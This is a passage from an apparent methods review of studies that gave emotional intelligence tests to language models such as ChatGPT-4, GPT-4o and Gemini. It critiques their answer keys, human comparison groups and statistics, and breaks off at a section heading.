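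The human score on GECo regulation is only six points above guessing, which probably understates what people know about coping. Test-takers choose what they would think, so someone who tends to brood may honestly choose the brooding thought. If the models treated the task as finding the right answer, part of the 30-point gap on this test comes from comparing the models' knowledge with people's habits.

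The STEM gap may also be overstated, because the human and model scores may be on different scales. Schlegel and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, but *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* explains that testers ordinarily give each answer credit equal to the share of experts who chose it. Because the experts often disagreed, the highest possible score on that scale is only about 73%, which is below the models' average of 78%.

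If the 52% human figure comes from the experts' shares, it understates how often people chose the best option. Its small standard deviation, 7 points compared with 13 on the STEU, would fit this explanation. People scored higher on shorter versions with right-or-wrong scoring, averaging 63% on 20 items in *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* and 69% on 18 items in the second half of Schlegel and colleagues' own study. The models would probably still be ahead, but by less than 26 points.

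### Which items the models missed

The six models largely succeeded and failed on the same items. Their intraclass correlation was .88, where 1 would mean that all six had identical results. The models also tended to do better on items that more people got right, with a correlation of .46.

Both figures cover 105 items, although the five full tests have 154. The three Geneva tests plus the published short forms of the STEM (18 items) and STEU (19 items) total exactly 105, so the team probably used only the short forms of those two tests for this comparison. If so, the two figures leave out 49 of the items used for the main scores.

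Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. The correlation of .46 between item difficulty for people and for models is weak support for this, since human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in model difficulty (.46² = .21). The correlation could also arise without any similarity in reasoning, because a confusing item, or one with a doubtful answer key, would lower both people's and models' scores.

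### Newer models

Developers have released much stronger models since January 2025, so 81% is an outdated estimate of how well a current model can do. But better reasoning would not necessarily raise every score. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, beat ChatGPT-4 by 13 points on the STEU and 8 on the STEM, but scored 8 points lower on GECo management.

GPT-4o's STEU result in *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) is consistent with Schlegel and colleagues' scores. A February 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times, *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?*, still described chatbots as consistently outperforming people on the available tests, but this was a general judgement and included no new scores.

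Some researchers now use the tests for other purposes. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models the STEU and a reworded STEM to test whether stored information about a user changes their answers. The correct answers should be the same for every user, so any change would be an error. To score a current model, a tester would do best to run the full tests again with the original instructions and publish the model's answer to every item.

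### ChatGPT-4 as a test writer

Schlegel and colleagues reasoned that it takes more knowledge of emotions to write good test items than to answer them. They gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed in its first run and asked it to write new items with an answer key. They adjusted the prompts until the items met the formal requirements, such as having the right coping strategies among the options. This produced 105 scenarios, including 18 for the STEM and 19 for the STEU to match the short forms.

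The new items might have been paraphrases of the old ones, so the team had 434 people compare every new scenario with every original one from the same test and rate their similarity from 1 to 7. Thirteen of the 105 new scenarios averaged 5 or more with at least one original. One of them, about a roommate who leaves dirty dishes around the house, averaged 5.7 for similarity to a STEM item about a housemate's mess in the kitchen. The team concluded that ChatGPT-4 had not simply paraphrased the originals. That seems fair for most of the items, although the model had just worked through the originals and could copy their form.

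Then 467 people in Britain and the United States, split into five groups of 90 to 97, each took the original and the new version of one test. They did not know that a language model had written the new version. They also took a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test.

| Test | Original, % correct | New version, % correct | Original, alpha | New version, alpha | Correlation between versions |
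|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69 | 93 | .48 | .58 | .35 |
| STEU, short form | 63 | 62 | .41 | .11 | .42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68 | 47 | .57 | .43 | .27 |
| GECo regulation | 54 | 65 | .76 | .94 | .74 |
| GECo management | 54 | 49 | .49 | .43 | .42 |
| All five | 62 | 63 | – | – | .46 |

The overall averages were statistically equivalent, but only because large differences cancelled out. The new STEM was 24 points easier than the original, and the new GEMOK-Blends was 21 points harder. On the new STEM, the average person missed about one item in 18, which leaves almost no room to distinguish good test-takers from very good ones. On a few items in the new GEMOK-Blends, hardly anyone chose the keyed answer. ChatGPT-4 wrote those keys, so the items may have been hard or the keys may have been wrong. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

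Internal consistency was weak for both versions of most tests, with alphas well below the TEQ's. This limits how closely two versions can agree. By a standard approximation,

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of version 1 × reliability of version 2).

If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the two versions of GECo management can correlate at most √(.49 × .43) = .46, so the observed .42 is almost as high as possible. For GEMOK-Blends the maximum is .50 but the observed correlation is only .27, so the two versions probably measure partly different things. For the STEU the maximum would be only .21, yet the versions correlated at .42. Alpha must be underestimating the STEU's reliability, perhaps because its items cover so many different emotions that they have little in common.

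GECo regulation is the exception, with an alpha of .94 for the new version and a correlation of .74 between versions. Every item offers both helpful and unhelpful thoughts, so people who reliably choose the helpful ones will score high on both versions, whatever the scenario.

The team had set limits in advance on how far the versions could differ and still count as equivalent. Only the difference in difficulty fell within them. The new tests correlated less with vocabulary (.14, compared with .24 for the originals) and with the second emotional intelligence test (.24, compared with .32). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could not rule out a meaningful one. In their blog post, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers made the stronger claim that difficulty, reliability and validity were similar. The paper is a better guide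 than the post, and in it they recommend using ChatGPT-4 to draft a pool of items but say that the drafts still need pilot studies with people.

### What the team concludes

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to manage them. They think ChatGPT-4 has at least cognitive empathy in this sense, and leave open whether AI can simulate affective empathy. The test scores support the claim about knowledge.

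They go further and argue that such systems can perform at their best in every interaction, while people have moods and get tired. Their experiments did not test this. The models chose among answers that someone else had written, and the situations were already summarised in a few sentences.

The team acknowledges that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance, and that single prompts do not test whether a model can use what someone told it earlier. The Psychiatric Times commentary argues that chatbots often do badly in these conditions, missing emotional cues and validating dangerous emotional states, especially with psychiatrically vulnerable people. *The Personalization Trap* brings the STEM a little closer to ordinary use by rewording a question about Alex's nerves as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation.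 What should I do?"

Schlegel and colleagues also warn that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and that the models learned mostly from Western text. But the short STEM and STEU seem to work in at least one other setting. When 904 employees of a Chinese technology company took translated versions, their average scores were similar to those in earlier Western studies. The employees were mostly college-educated and in three big cities, so the result doesn't establish that the answer keys apply across China.

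Verbal knowledge may explain some of the models' success. MacCann found that both the STEU and the STEM were strongly related to vocabulary among 207 psychology students. Austin later tested 339 students and found that only the STEU correlated with intelligence. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, the short STEU correlated with vocabulary at .37, but the short STEM did not correlate with it. Verbal knowledge is therefore a more plausible explanation for a high STEU score than for a high STEM score.

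### When the key is open to dispute

In one STEM item, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing an equipment malfunction. *Assessing EI*, the supplement in which MacCann and Roberts published their items, gives the experts' average rating of each option and the share who picked it as best. Half the experts said Teo should ignore the accusation, and half said he should explain that the malfunction was not his fault. None picked the option with the highest average rating, which was to learn more about the equipment. A tester who marks answers right or wrong has to decide what counts as correct for this item, and a model could lose the point for an answer that half the experts picked.

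Teo's item is the oddest of seven, out of 44, in which the option with the best rating is not the one most experts picked. In two more, the vote was tied. A model that missed those nine items and got everything else right would score 80%, close to the 78% that the models averaged. The models may have missed different items, though, and checking this would require their answers to each item. MacCann and Roberts dropped 14 items before their second study, including five of these nine, but Schlegel and colleagues gave the models all 44.

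The STEU avoids split votes by taking its answer key from a theory, but it is open to Mayer and colleagues' objection to such keys. One item describes someone who believes that another person harmed them on purpose and that little can be done about it. The options are dislike, rage, jealousy, surprise and anxiety. In Roseman's theory, people feel dislike when they feel powerless against someone else's actions, and anger when they feel strong. The correct answer is therefore "dislike" rather than "rage", though many people in that situation would say they were furious.

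Magda Arnold's 1960 theory, as Roseman and colleagues present it, includes joy but not relief, so it could not produce the STEU's answer about Eve's neighbour. Roseman and colleagues tested Roseman's own theory by asking people to recall real emotional experiences and rate the events that caused them. The results supported many of the theory's predictions but not all, and the researchers proposed revisions. According to the theory, two people can also judge the same event differently and feel different emotions. A two-sentence test item has to leave out much of the information needed to tell how its character judges the event.

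A wrong answer can mean that the model misread the situation, or that it gave a reasonable answer the key does not allow. Testers can often tell which by looking at the option the model chose. A model that tells Surbhi to leave his new job, which none of the experts recommended, has made a real mistake. If several models choose the same "wrong" option and many experts chose it too, the key is more likely to be at fault. It helps to report the STEM score both with and without the nine disputed items. ChatGPT-o1's 8-point lead over ChatGPT-4 on the STEM is between three and four items, so a few doubtful keys could account for all of it.

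## Giving tests marked by raters, by agreement with people, or from photographs

In the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), the test-taker reads 20 scenes of two to four sentences, each involving one other person, and writes how they and the other person would feel. The only requirement is to use the word "feel". Trained raters score the answers without a list of right ones. Tests with consensus scoring use no raters and score an answer by how well it agrees with those of a human sample. Because of how the scores are calculated, a model can beat the human average under either method without understanding anyone better than people do.

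### How raters score the LEAS

Lane and Smith (2021), in *Levels of Emotional Awareness*, explain that raters look up an answer's emotion words in a glossary and record the highest level the answer reaches, however long it is. Raters do not judge whether the feelings suit the scene. Most of the sample answers below come from Herpertz, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness*.

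| Level | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thoughts only | "I would think he was wrong" |
| 1 | A bodily sensation | "I would have a severe headache" |
| 2 | An urge to act, or a vaguely good or bad feeling | "Both of us would feel bad" |
| 3 | One specific emotion | "I would feel sad" |
| 4 | Two or more specific emotions | "I would feel sad and angry about myself" |
| 5 | Different mixed feelings in each person | "I would feel sad and angry; the other person would feel happy and relieved" |

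The rater gives up to 4 points for the test-taker's description of their own feelings and up to 4 for their description of the other person's. The score for the scene is the higher of the two, or 5 if both reach 4 and the descriptions differ. The maximum over 20 scenes is 100.

A test-taker could therefore score 100 by copying the last sentence of the table into all 20 answers. For the scene in which a doctor phones to say that the test-taker's mother has died, the copied answer would be that the doctor would feel happy and relieved.

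A model could also score well while refusing to say how it would feel. In *How Is Emotional Awareness Related to Emotion Regulation Strategies* (Subic-Wrana, Beutel and colleagues, 2014), a person who writes that they don't know how they would feel gets 1 point for that half of the answer. A model that did this every time, but always described mixed feelings in the other person, would still get 4 points per scene and 80 in total, compared with an average of 59 for French women.

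### ChatGPT's 85 and 98

Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, gave the LEAS to the free version of ChatGPT in January 2023 and again in February. They believed ChatGPT could not have or report its own emotions, so they replaced "you" with "human" and asked what a human would feel in each scene. They started a new chat for every scene and compared the scores with those of 750 French people.

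| Score | French men | French women | ChatGPT, January | ChatGPT, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main character (0–80) | 49.2 | 53.9 | 72 | 79 |
| Other person (0–80) | 46.0 | 48.7 | 68 | 78 |
| Total (0–100) | 56.2 | 58.9 | 85 | 98 |

The paper's main figures are 2.84 and 4.26 standard deviations above the general population. Both use the women's average and standard deviation: (85 − 58.94)/9.16 = 2.84 and (98 − 58.94)/9.16 = 4.26. The gaps are slightly larger when measured against the men's. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT between the two sessions, which may explain the rise. A third run five days later gave 96, and ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25 on five new scenes that the researchers wrote.

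Changing "you" to "human" made it possible to give ChatGPT the test, but it also changed what half of the test measures. People who take the LEAS describe how they imagine they would feel, whereas ChatGPT had to predict the feelings of two other people. Its main-character score of 79 therefore has no real counterpart in the French norms, where that column records how people described themselves. The study supports a claim about describing other people's emotions, which is only part of what psychologists mean by emotional awareness.

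The new wording may also have made high scores easier to get. In one scene, a person whose doctor has told them to avoid fatty food is invited out for pizza. In February, ChatGPT answered that the human may feel conflicted, frustrated or disappointed, or may feel empowered and proud. Someone imagining themselves in the scene would normally describe one reaction, but ChatGPT listed the reactions of several possible people. Such a list contains the same emotion words as a description of one person's mixed feelings.

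Because the scale doesn't measure whether feelings fit the scene, Elyoseph and colleagues had two licensed psychologists rate this separately. Their average rating was 9.76 out of 10, so ChatGPT was clearly not choosing emotion words at random. But the psychologists rated no human answers, so we can't tell from their ratings whether ChatGPT's answers were more fitting than people's.

### Do longer answers score higher?

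People who write longer answers on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) usually score higher. Herpertz and colleagues tested 208 Germans and found that LEAS scores correlated at .60 with the number of words written and at .59 with the number of different words. Lane and Smith report that earlier studies range from no relationship to a correlation of .71. Repetition doesn't raise the score, since only the highest level counts, but a long answer has more room for a second emotion and for the other person's feelings.

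Elyoseph and colleagues printed ChatGPT's answers from both sessions for five scenes, and the later answer was longer in all five. In a scene where a boss praises someone's work, the answer grew from 35 words in January to 98 in February. The additions included relief, gratitude and the boss's pride. Part of the 13-point rise may therefore come from a wordier style.

Lane and Smith are wary of correcting for length, because describing mixed feelings takes words and being able to say a lot about how one feels is itself a sign of emotional awareness. The German data give them some support. People with higher LEAS scores were better at recognising emotions in photographs of faces, and the correlation only fell from .34 to .28 after the researchers allowed for word count and vocabulary. This suggests that the scale measures more than wordiness in people, but it is not evidence about a chatbot,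 which may write long answers to everything because its developers trained it to be thorough.

Effort is another difference. Lane and Smith describe the LEAS as a measure of what people typically do, and people score higher when researchers pay them to try their hardest. The French volunteers did not know that naming more emotions would raise their scores, and many probably wrote only a short sentence.

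Herpertz and colleagues also wrote a program that scores the German LEAS by looking up words in a 1,093-entry list. Its totals correlated at .97 with a trained rater's and differed from them by less than a point on average. The program makes it easier to score hundreds of runs, but its close agreement with the rater also shows how little the score depends on what the sentences mean. For a fair comparison, the tester should limit everyone's answers to the same length and mix the model's with people's, so that raters who don't know which are which can judge fit as well as level. Even with these changes, a scale on which ChatGPT scored 98 out of 100 in early 2023 has almost no room to show whether newer models are better.

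### Marking by distance from the crowd

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test with consensus scoring, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). In each of 40 scenes, the test-taker divides 10 points among four emotions according to how strongly the character would feel them. The scoring key is the average answer of 541 students in China.

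In one scene, a woman's model aeroplane falls out of the sky a minute after take-off, and on inspecting it she finds a part that she could improve. The students' average answer was 3.56 points for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. The score for a scene is the distance between the test-taker's four numbers (a) and the key's (k):

distance = √[(a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²].

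The raw score is the average distance over the 40 scenes, so lower is better. The students averaged 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.822. Wang and colleagues converted raw scores to an emotional quotient (EQ), which like IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − raw score) / 0.822.

GPT-4's raw score was 1.89, which gives 100 + 15 × 0.90/0.822 = 116.4. The paper gives 117, and rounding in the published figures is enough to explain the difference. GPT-4 did better than 89% of the students.

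The next table applies the formulas to four possible answers about the aeroplane. The last column gives the EQ of someone whose answers were that far from the key in every scene.

| Expectant, excited, joyful, frustrated | Distance | EQ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.56, 3.09, 1.78, 1.57 (the key itself) | 0 | 151 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.76 | 137 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.69 | 120 |
| 2, 1, 1, 6 | 5.20 | 56 |

The test-taker in the bottom row thinks that a woman whose aeroplane has just crashed would mostly be frustrated, which is a reasonable opinion but gets a very low score. The test-taker in the third row answers without using the story and still comes closer to the key than GPT-4 did on average.

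The same happens in the other scene that Wang and colleagues print with its key, about an aunt with a tumour that doctors probably cannot cure. An answer that gives every emotion equal points is only 1.12 from that key. Averaging over hundreds of people smooths out their strong opinions, so an answer that spreads its points tends to be closer to the key than one that gives most of them to a few emotions.

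Two of the 40 scenes are too few to show what a model would score on the full test by giving every option equal points. But the answer key is online, so anyone who gives the SECEU to a model can calculate that baseline first. If it is near 117, a model could match GPT-4's score just by dividing its points equally.

### What "superhuman" means on such a test

The student closest to the key had a raw score of 1.40, an EQ of about 125. A model could in principle reach 151, but only by reproducing the students' averages to the second decimal place. If it understood the woman with the aeroplane better than the students did and answered accordingly, it would lose points. A very high EQ means the model predicts the average student's opinion better than individual students do.

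That is still a useful skill for guessing how most people would see a situation, though training on human writing may give language models an advantage in it.

Wang and colleagues defend the key by citing three experts who took the test. Each beat at least 73% of the students, and their average beat 99%. If the researchers averaged the experts' answers before scoring them, the jump to 99% is less impressive than it looks, because averaging the answers of almost any three sensible people would reduce the effect of their individual opinions and bring the result closer to the crowd's.

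The comparison with the students was also uneven in the models' favour. The published table gives each model's best result after the researchers had tried several prompts, whereas the students took the test once. The older OpenAI models DaVinci, Curie and Babbage, listed with EQs of 87, 102 and 100, could not answer a single scene without such help.

### Similar scores, different patterns

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models and people found the same scenes difficult. They correlated each model's 40 distances with the students' average distances for the same scenes. If a model's correlation was much weaker than a typical student's, they concluded that the model used a qualitatively different mechanism.

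| Model | EQ | Correlation with the students' pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 117 | .28 |
| Vicuna | 105 | −.02 |
| Alpaca | 104 | .03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 103 | .04 |
| Babbage | 100 | −.12 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91 | −.04 |
| Koala | 83 | .43 |

An EQ alone does not show whether a model gets the same scenes wrong as people do. Vicuna and Alpaca scored slightly above the human average, but their errors were on different scenes from people's. Koala scored badly overall, but it had trouble with the same scenes as people.

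The conclusion about mechanisms goes too far, though. Individual students correlated with the rest of the students at only .20 on average, so the human pattern is faint. The researchers set their limit one standard deviation below that, at about .03, and by that rule roughly 15% of the students would also count as using a non-human mechanism. A correlation over 40 scenes also has a standard error of about .16, so Alpaca's .03 is only about one standard error below the typical student, too small a gap to suggest a different way of thinking.

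### GPT-4 on the MSCEIT

The original MSCEIT covers several areas of emotional intelligence, so it can show where a model is strong or weak. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Russian version three times in quick succession, starting a new chat for each question. They left out the two picture sections, which test the perception of emotions, because GPT-4 could not yet handle images well. Scores are on the same scale as the SECEU's EQ. The last column shows how many questions GPT-4 did not answer the same way all three times.

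| Area and task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Questions with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Using emotions** | 85 | 86 | 88 | |
| Feelings that help with an activity | 81 | 73 | 74 | 40% |
| Matching sensations to emotions | 90 | 100 | 104 | 40% |
| **Understanding emotions** | 124 | 128 | 117 | |
| How emotions change | 116 | 120 | 116 | 10% |
| How emotions blend | 120 | 123 | 110 | 25% |
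| **Managing emotions** | 108 | 103 | 110 | |
| One's own | 107 | 106 | 112 | 15% |
| Other people's | 106 | 101 | 106 | 0% |

The 0% in the bottom row must be a mistake, since the score could not have moved from 106 to 101 and back if every answer had stayed the same.

GPT-4 was well above average at understanding emotions, slightly above average at managing them and about one standard deviation below average at using them to help thinking. Its score for understanding emotions ranged from 117 to 128 across runs, so a single run would have been misleading. Its lead over people in managing emotions was much smaller than ChatGPT-4's lead on the STEM and on the management part of the GECo, so whether GPT-4 seems good at managing emotions depends heavily on the test.

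Vzorin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did badly at using emotions because this skill draws on personal and partly unconscious experience, which a model can't easily learn from internet text. That may be right, but GPT-4 also changed its answers most often on the two tasks that test this skill. People's answers to the corresponding part of the MSCEIT 2 were not very consistent either. GPT-4's low, unstable score could therefore be due to unclear questions rather than a lack of experience.

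The high scores need to be interpreted as carefully as an EQ on the SECEU. Vzorin and colleagues write that most emotional intelligence tests derive their correct answers from people's average answers. On a test scored that way, a score of 128 for understanding means that GPT-4's answers agreed with those of the human sample more closely than most members' answers agreed with each other.

In the third run, the team also asked GPT-4 to explain its answers to the questions on understanding, and two psychologists sorted the 25 explanations by how much reasoning they contained. One question describes Maria, who is overcome with shame and starts to feel worthless, and asks what she felt next. GPT-4 chose "ashamed" and did little more than paraphrase the question to explain why. The psychologists judged five of the 19 explanations for correct answers to be meaningless, while two of the six wrong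 answers came with clear and explicit logic. The proportions are uncertain with so few cases, but testers evidently should not treat a good explanation as proof of a correct answer, or a correct answer as proof of a good explanation.

### Photographs of eyes

Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, gave Reading the Mind in the Eyes to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard soon after ChatGPT-4 became able to process images. They showed each model the 36 photographs one at a time in a single conversation, with the test's original instructions, and later repeated the test in a new conversation. A comparison group of 122 British adults had averaged 26.2 correct answers.

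| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 26 | 27 |
| Bard | 10 | 12 |
| Expected from guessing | 9 | 9 |

ChatGPT-4 performed like an average person and changed its answer for only two photographs. Bard did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that Bard's training images may have come with fewer emotional labels, but they had no way to check.

The same pilot included the LEAS, again with "human" in place of "you", and both models scored 97 out of 100. In people, according to Lane and Smith, higher LEAS scores go with higher scores on the eyes test, but Bard did no better than guessing on the eyes test. Testers therefore can't assume that skills that go together in people also go together in a model, and a high score on a written test is no evidence that a model can read faces.

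### Upside-down eyes and other faces

The original test uses photographs cropped from magazines, and all the faces are White. Handley, Kubota and colleagues (2019) later published a free version with 36 photographs of Black faces in *Black "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" task*, and *Development and validation of the Korean version* describes a test with Asian faces. *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that includes both White and non-White faces, with simpler vocabulary and high-resolution colour photographs.

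In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) gave the original test to GPT-4o 50 times and to 51 people, and the multiracial version to GPT-4o 400 times and to 400 people. Half the model's runs used upside-down photographs. Turning a face upside down keeps every detail but makes the expression harder for people to read, so comparing results for upright and upside-down faces can show whether a model processes faces as people do.

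GPT-4o beat people on both tests when the photographs were the right way up. When the photographs in the original test were upside down, people's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by more than 50. On the multiracial test with upside-down faces, GPT-4o scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was making consistent mistakes. For example, it often labelled threatening eyes "scared", which was the mistake people were least likely to make. Strachan and colleagues think GPT-4o probably saw far fewer upside-down faces than upright ones in training.

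The result with upside-down photographs shows that a score above the human average can depend on conditions that matter much less to people. GPT-4o also repeated the same mistakes more consistently than groups of people with the same average accuracy. When a researcher pools different people's answers, their errors partly cancel out, but more runs of GPT-4o would mostly repeat its errors.

GPT-4o was also more accurate on White faces than on non-White faces, while the people tested showed no significant difference. The original test could not have revealed this gap. Overall averages hide such gaps, and would have hidden people's advantage on fear in Williams and Rosman's images of eyes. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for each group of faces and each emotion.

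GPT-4o sometimes replied that it could not tell the emotion from the eyes alone. Strachan and colleagues counted these replies as missing and repeated the few runs that contained only such replies. This is reasonable for finding out what the model can recognise, but a study of what users would get from it should include these replies in its results.

### A film instead of photographs

Real expressions move and come with words and tones of voice. The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) is a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party. It pauses for 45 multiple-choice questions about what the characters think, feel or intend. Each question's three wrong options represent different mistakes: reading too much into a character's mind, reading too little, or ignoring mental states.

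Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *The next frontier in mindreading*, uploaded the film to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and ran the test six times, twice at each of three temperature settings. Gemini scored between 36 and 40, averaging 38.5, while 1,230 American students had averaged 33.2. Gemini's scores ranged from the 69th to the 88th percentile of the students, which is good but within the ordinary human range.

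The researchers report that the difference from the students' average is statistically significant (p = .025). But their calculation treats the six runs as six different test-takers. The runs all came from one model, and pairs at the same temperature gave largely the same answers, so they provide much less information than six people would.

The same problem weakens the comparison of Gemini's mistakes with the students'. Gemini's wrong answers underinterpreted characters' mental states 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the students, and overinterpreted them 41% of the time, compared with 47%. The difference was not significant, but Gemini made only 39 errors, many of them presumably the same error repeated across runs, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

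It is also unclear how much Gemini learned from watching, because the characters talk throughout the film and a model that is good at written tests might answer many of the questions from the dialogue. Refoua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate sight from sound and recommend a test with the picture alone. A tester could also give the model only a transcript. If the score barely dropped, the film would have added little to a written test. *When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2025) tests three Gemini models more directly, on body gestures and tone of voice.

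## Comparing a model's score with human norms

When researchers report that a model did better than humans, they usually mean that its score was above the average of some group of people. To say how far above, they divide the gap by the group's standard deviation:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

If people's scores follow a bell curve, z converts to a percentile, the share of people who scored lower than the model. A z of 0 is the 50th percentile, 1 is the 84th and 2 is the 98th. The average and standard deviation come from the comparison group, so the result depends heavily on which people the researcher chooses for that group.

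### One score, four groups of people

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman compared GPT-4o's score of 80% on the STEU with the results of University of Sydney psychology students reported in *Emotional Intelligence as Assessed by Situational Judgment and Emotion Recognition Tests* (MacCann, Pearce and Roberts, 2011). Schlegel and colleagues compared their six models with an earlier, lower-scoring group of Australian students. The table lists GPT-4o's score alongside those of both Australian groups, the British students Austin tested, and the adults who took the short STEU in the second half of Schlegel and colleagues' study.

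| People | Items they took | Average (SD), % | GPT-4o's z | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Australian students | All 42 | 60 (13) | 1.5 | 94th |
| 331 British students | All 42 | 68 (9) | 1.4 | 91st |
| 94 British and American adults | 19 of the 42 | 63 (13) | 1.3 | 90th |
| 118 Sydney psychology students | 25 of the 42, plus 15 new ones | 71 (11) | 0.8 | 79th |

Samples this small leave the percentiles uncertain by several points. The 95% range is roughly 91st to 96th for the first group and 73rd to 85th for the last. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

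The test items are a more likely explanation for the gap between the two percentiles. To test whether understanding fear, understanding anger and understanding sadness are separate skills, MacCann and colleagues wrote 15 new items about those emotions and kept the 25 old ones that agreed best with the rest of the test. GPT-4o never took this version, so its 79th percentile comes from comparing scores on two different tests. Austin's students took the original 42 items, which makes the 91st percentile a sounder figure for GPT-4o, although it only ranks the model against British students.

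The Sydney students were also first-years, with a median age of 19, who took part for course credit, so Williams and Rosman's description of them as having formal training in psychology makes them sound more expert than they were. Twenty of the 118 were not native English speakers. MacCann's 2006 thesis describes what appears to be the same study, so the students' answers are probably at least 18 years older than GPT-4o's.

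For models nearer the human average, the choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71% on the STEU, which is exactly average for the Sydney students but at the 80th percentile of the 200 Australians. Copilot scored 59%, which is at the 14th percentile of the Sydney students and the 47th percentile of the Australians. Neither result fits the study's summary that large models consistently outperformed humans on tests of cognitive empathy.

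The human comparison groups for the short stories about white lies and double bluffs were all children. The "most capable human group" that three models surpassed was 46 British eight-year-olds, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with adults.

A single large sample with labelled subgroups avoids much of this trouble. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave a vocabulary test to two chatbots and compared them with 9,093 people, grouped by education and by whether English was their first language. Over three sessions, ChatGPT scored 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations above the average for the whole sample. On the same scale, native speakers who had finished high school averaged 0.59, and those with a doctorate averaged 1.23. ChatGPT was therefore far ahead of the first group and slightly ahead of the second. The sample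 was large but not representative of any country.

### Runs counted as people

For the STEM, Schlegel and colleagues report a t test with 170 degrees of freedom and an effect size of d = 4.08. In this kind of test, the degrees of freedom are the number of test-takers minus two, so the analysis counted 172 test-takers. Of these, 112 were students, so the other 60 were the ten runs of each of the six models.

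As in the film study of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the calculation treats ten more runs of one model like ten more people:

d = gap between the averages / pooled standard deviation

t = d / √(1/number of people + 1/number of runs).

Adding runs shrinks the second fraction under the square root, which makes t larger. It also affects d, because the pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the students (7 points) with the narrower spread of the runs (5 points), and gets closer to 5 as runs are added. The next table shows what the STEM results would have been if the researchers had run each model a different number of times and found the same averages and spreads.

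| Runs per model | Degrees of freedom | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 3.75 | 9 |
| 10 (the actual study) | 170 | 4.08 | 25 |
| 100 | 710 | 4.85 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 6,110 | 5.16 | 54 |

The models are no better at managing emotions in the last row than in the first. Dividing the gap by the students' standard deviation alone gives 3.7 in every row.

Even 3.7 standard deviations is probably far too high, because the students' small standard deviation may come from a different way of scoring the STEM. When 90 adults took the 18-item short form with right-or-wrong scoring, they averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The models' 78% is 0.6 standard deviations above that, at the 74th percentile. This comparison isn't fair either, since the models' figure covers all 44 items. But anyone quoting the effect should name the human sample, because changing the sample shrinks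 the effect from four standard deviations to less than one.

A better analysis would treat each model's average as one observation, giving six observations instead of 60. The standard error of the gap then rises from 1.0 to 1.5 points on the STEM and from 2.4 to 3.3 points on the management part of the GECo. All five gaps are still much too large to be due to chance, so the result holds, but the mistake makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

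The results from six models show that each of these products scored above a particular group's average in the winter of 2024–25, and how much the products differed. They are weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers chose well-known systems rather than a random sample, three of the six (the two ChatGPT models and Copilot) relied on OpenAI's technology, and all six tended to miss the same items.

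Running a test more times does not show how a model would do on other questions. If the STEU's 42 items are a sample of all the situations a tester could have asked about, a score of 80% has a standard error of about √(0.8 × 0.2/42), or 6 percentage points, however many times the model answers those same items.

*Heartificial Intelligence* has a related problem, since two of its tests leave out individual people's scores. It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every model score with every human score and counts how often the model's is higher. For the short stories the count is 16, the maximum with four scores on each side. Those scores are the averages for the four kinds of story, so the 46 eight-year-olds are represented by only four numbers. Entering the printed averages reproduces the published p-value of .021.

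On a test using photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and 200 students in Milan averaged 67%, but the study found no significant difference (p = .334) and called GPT-4o's performance human-like. The statistical test compared only six averages for GPT-4o with six for the students, one for each emotion, so it could easily miss a real 16-point lead.

### When the scale runs out

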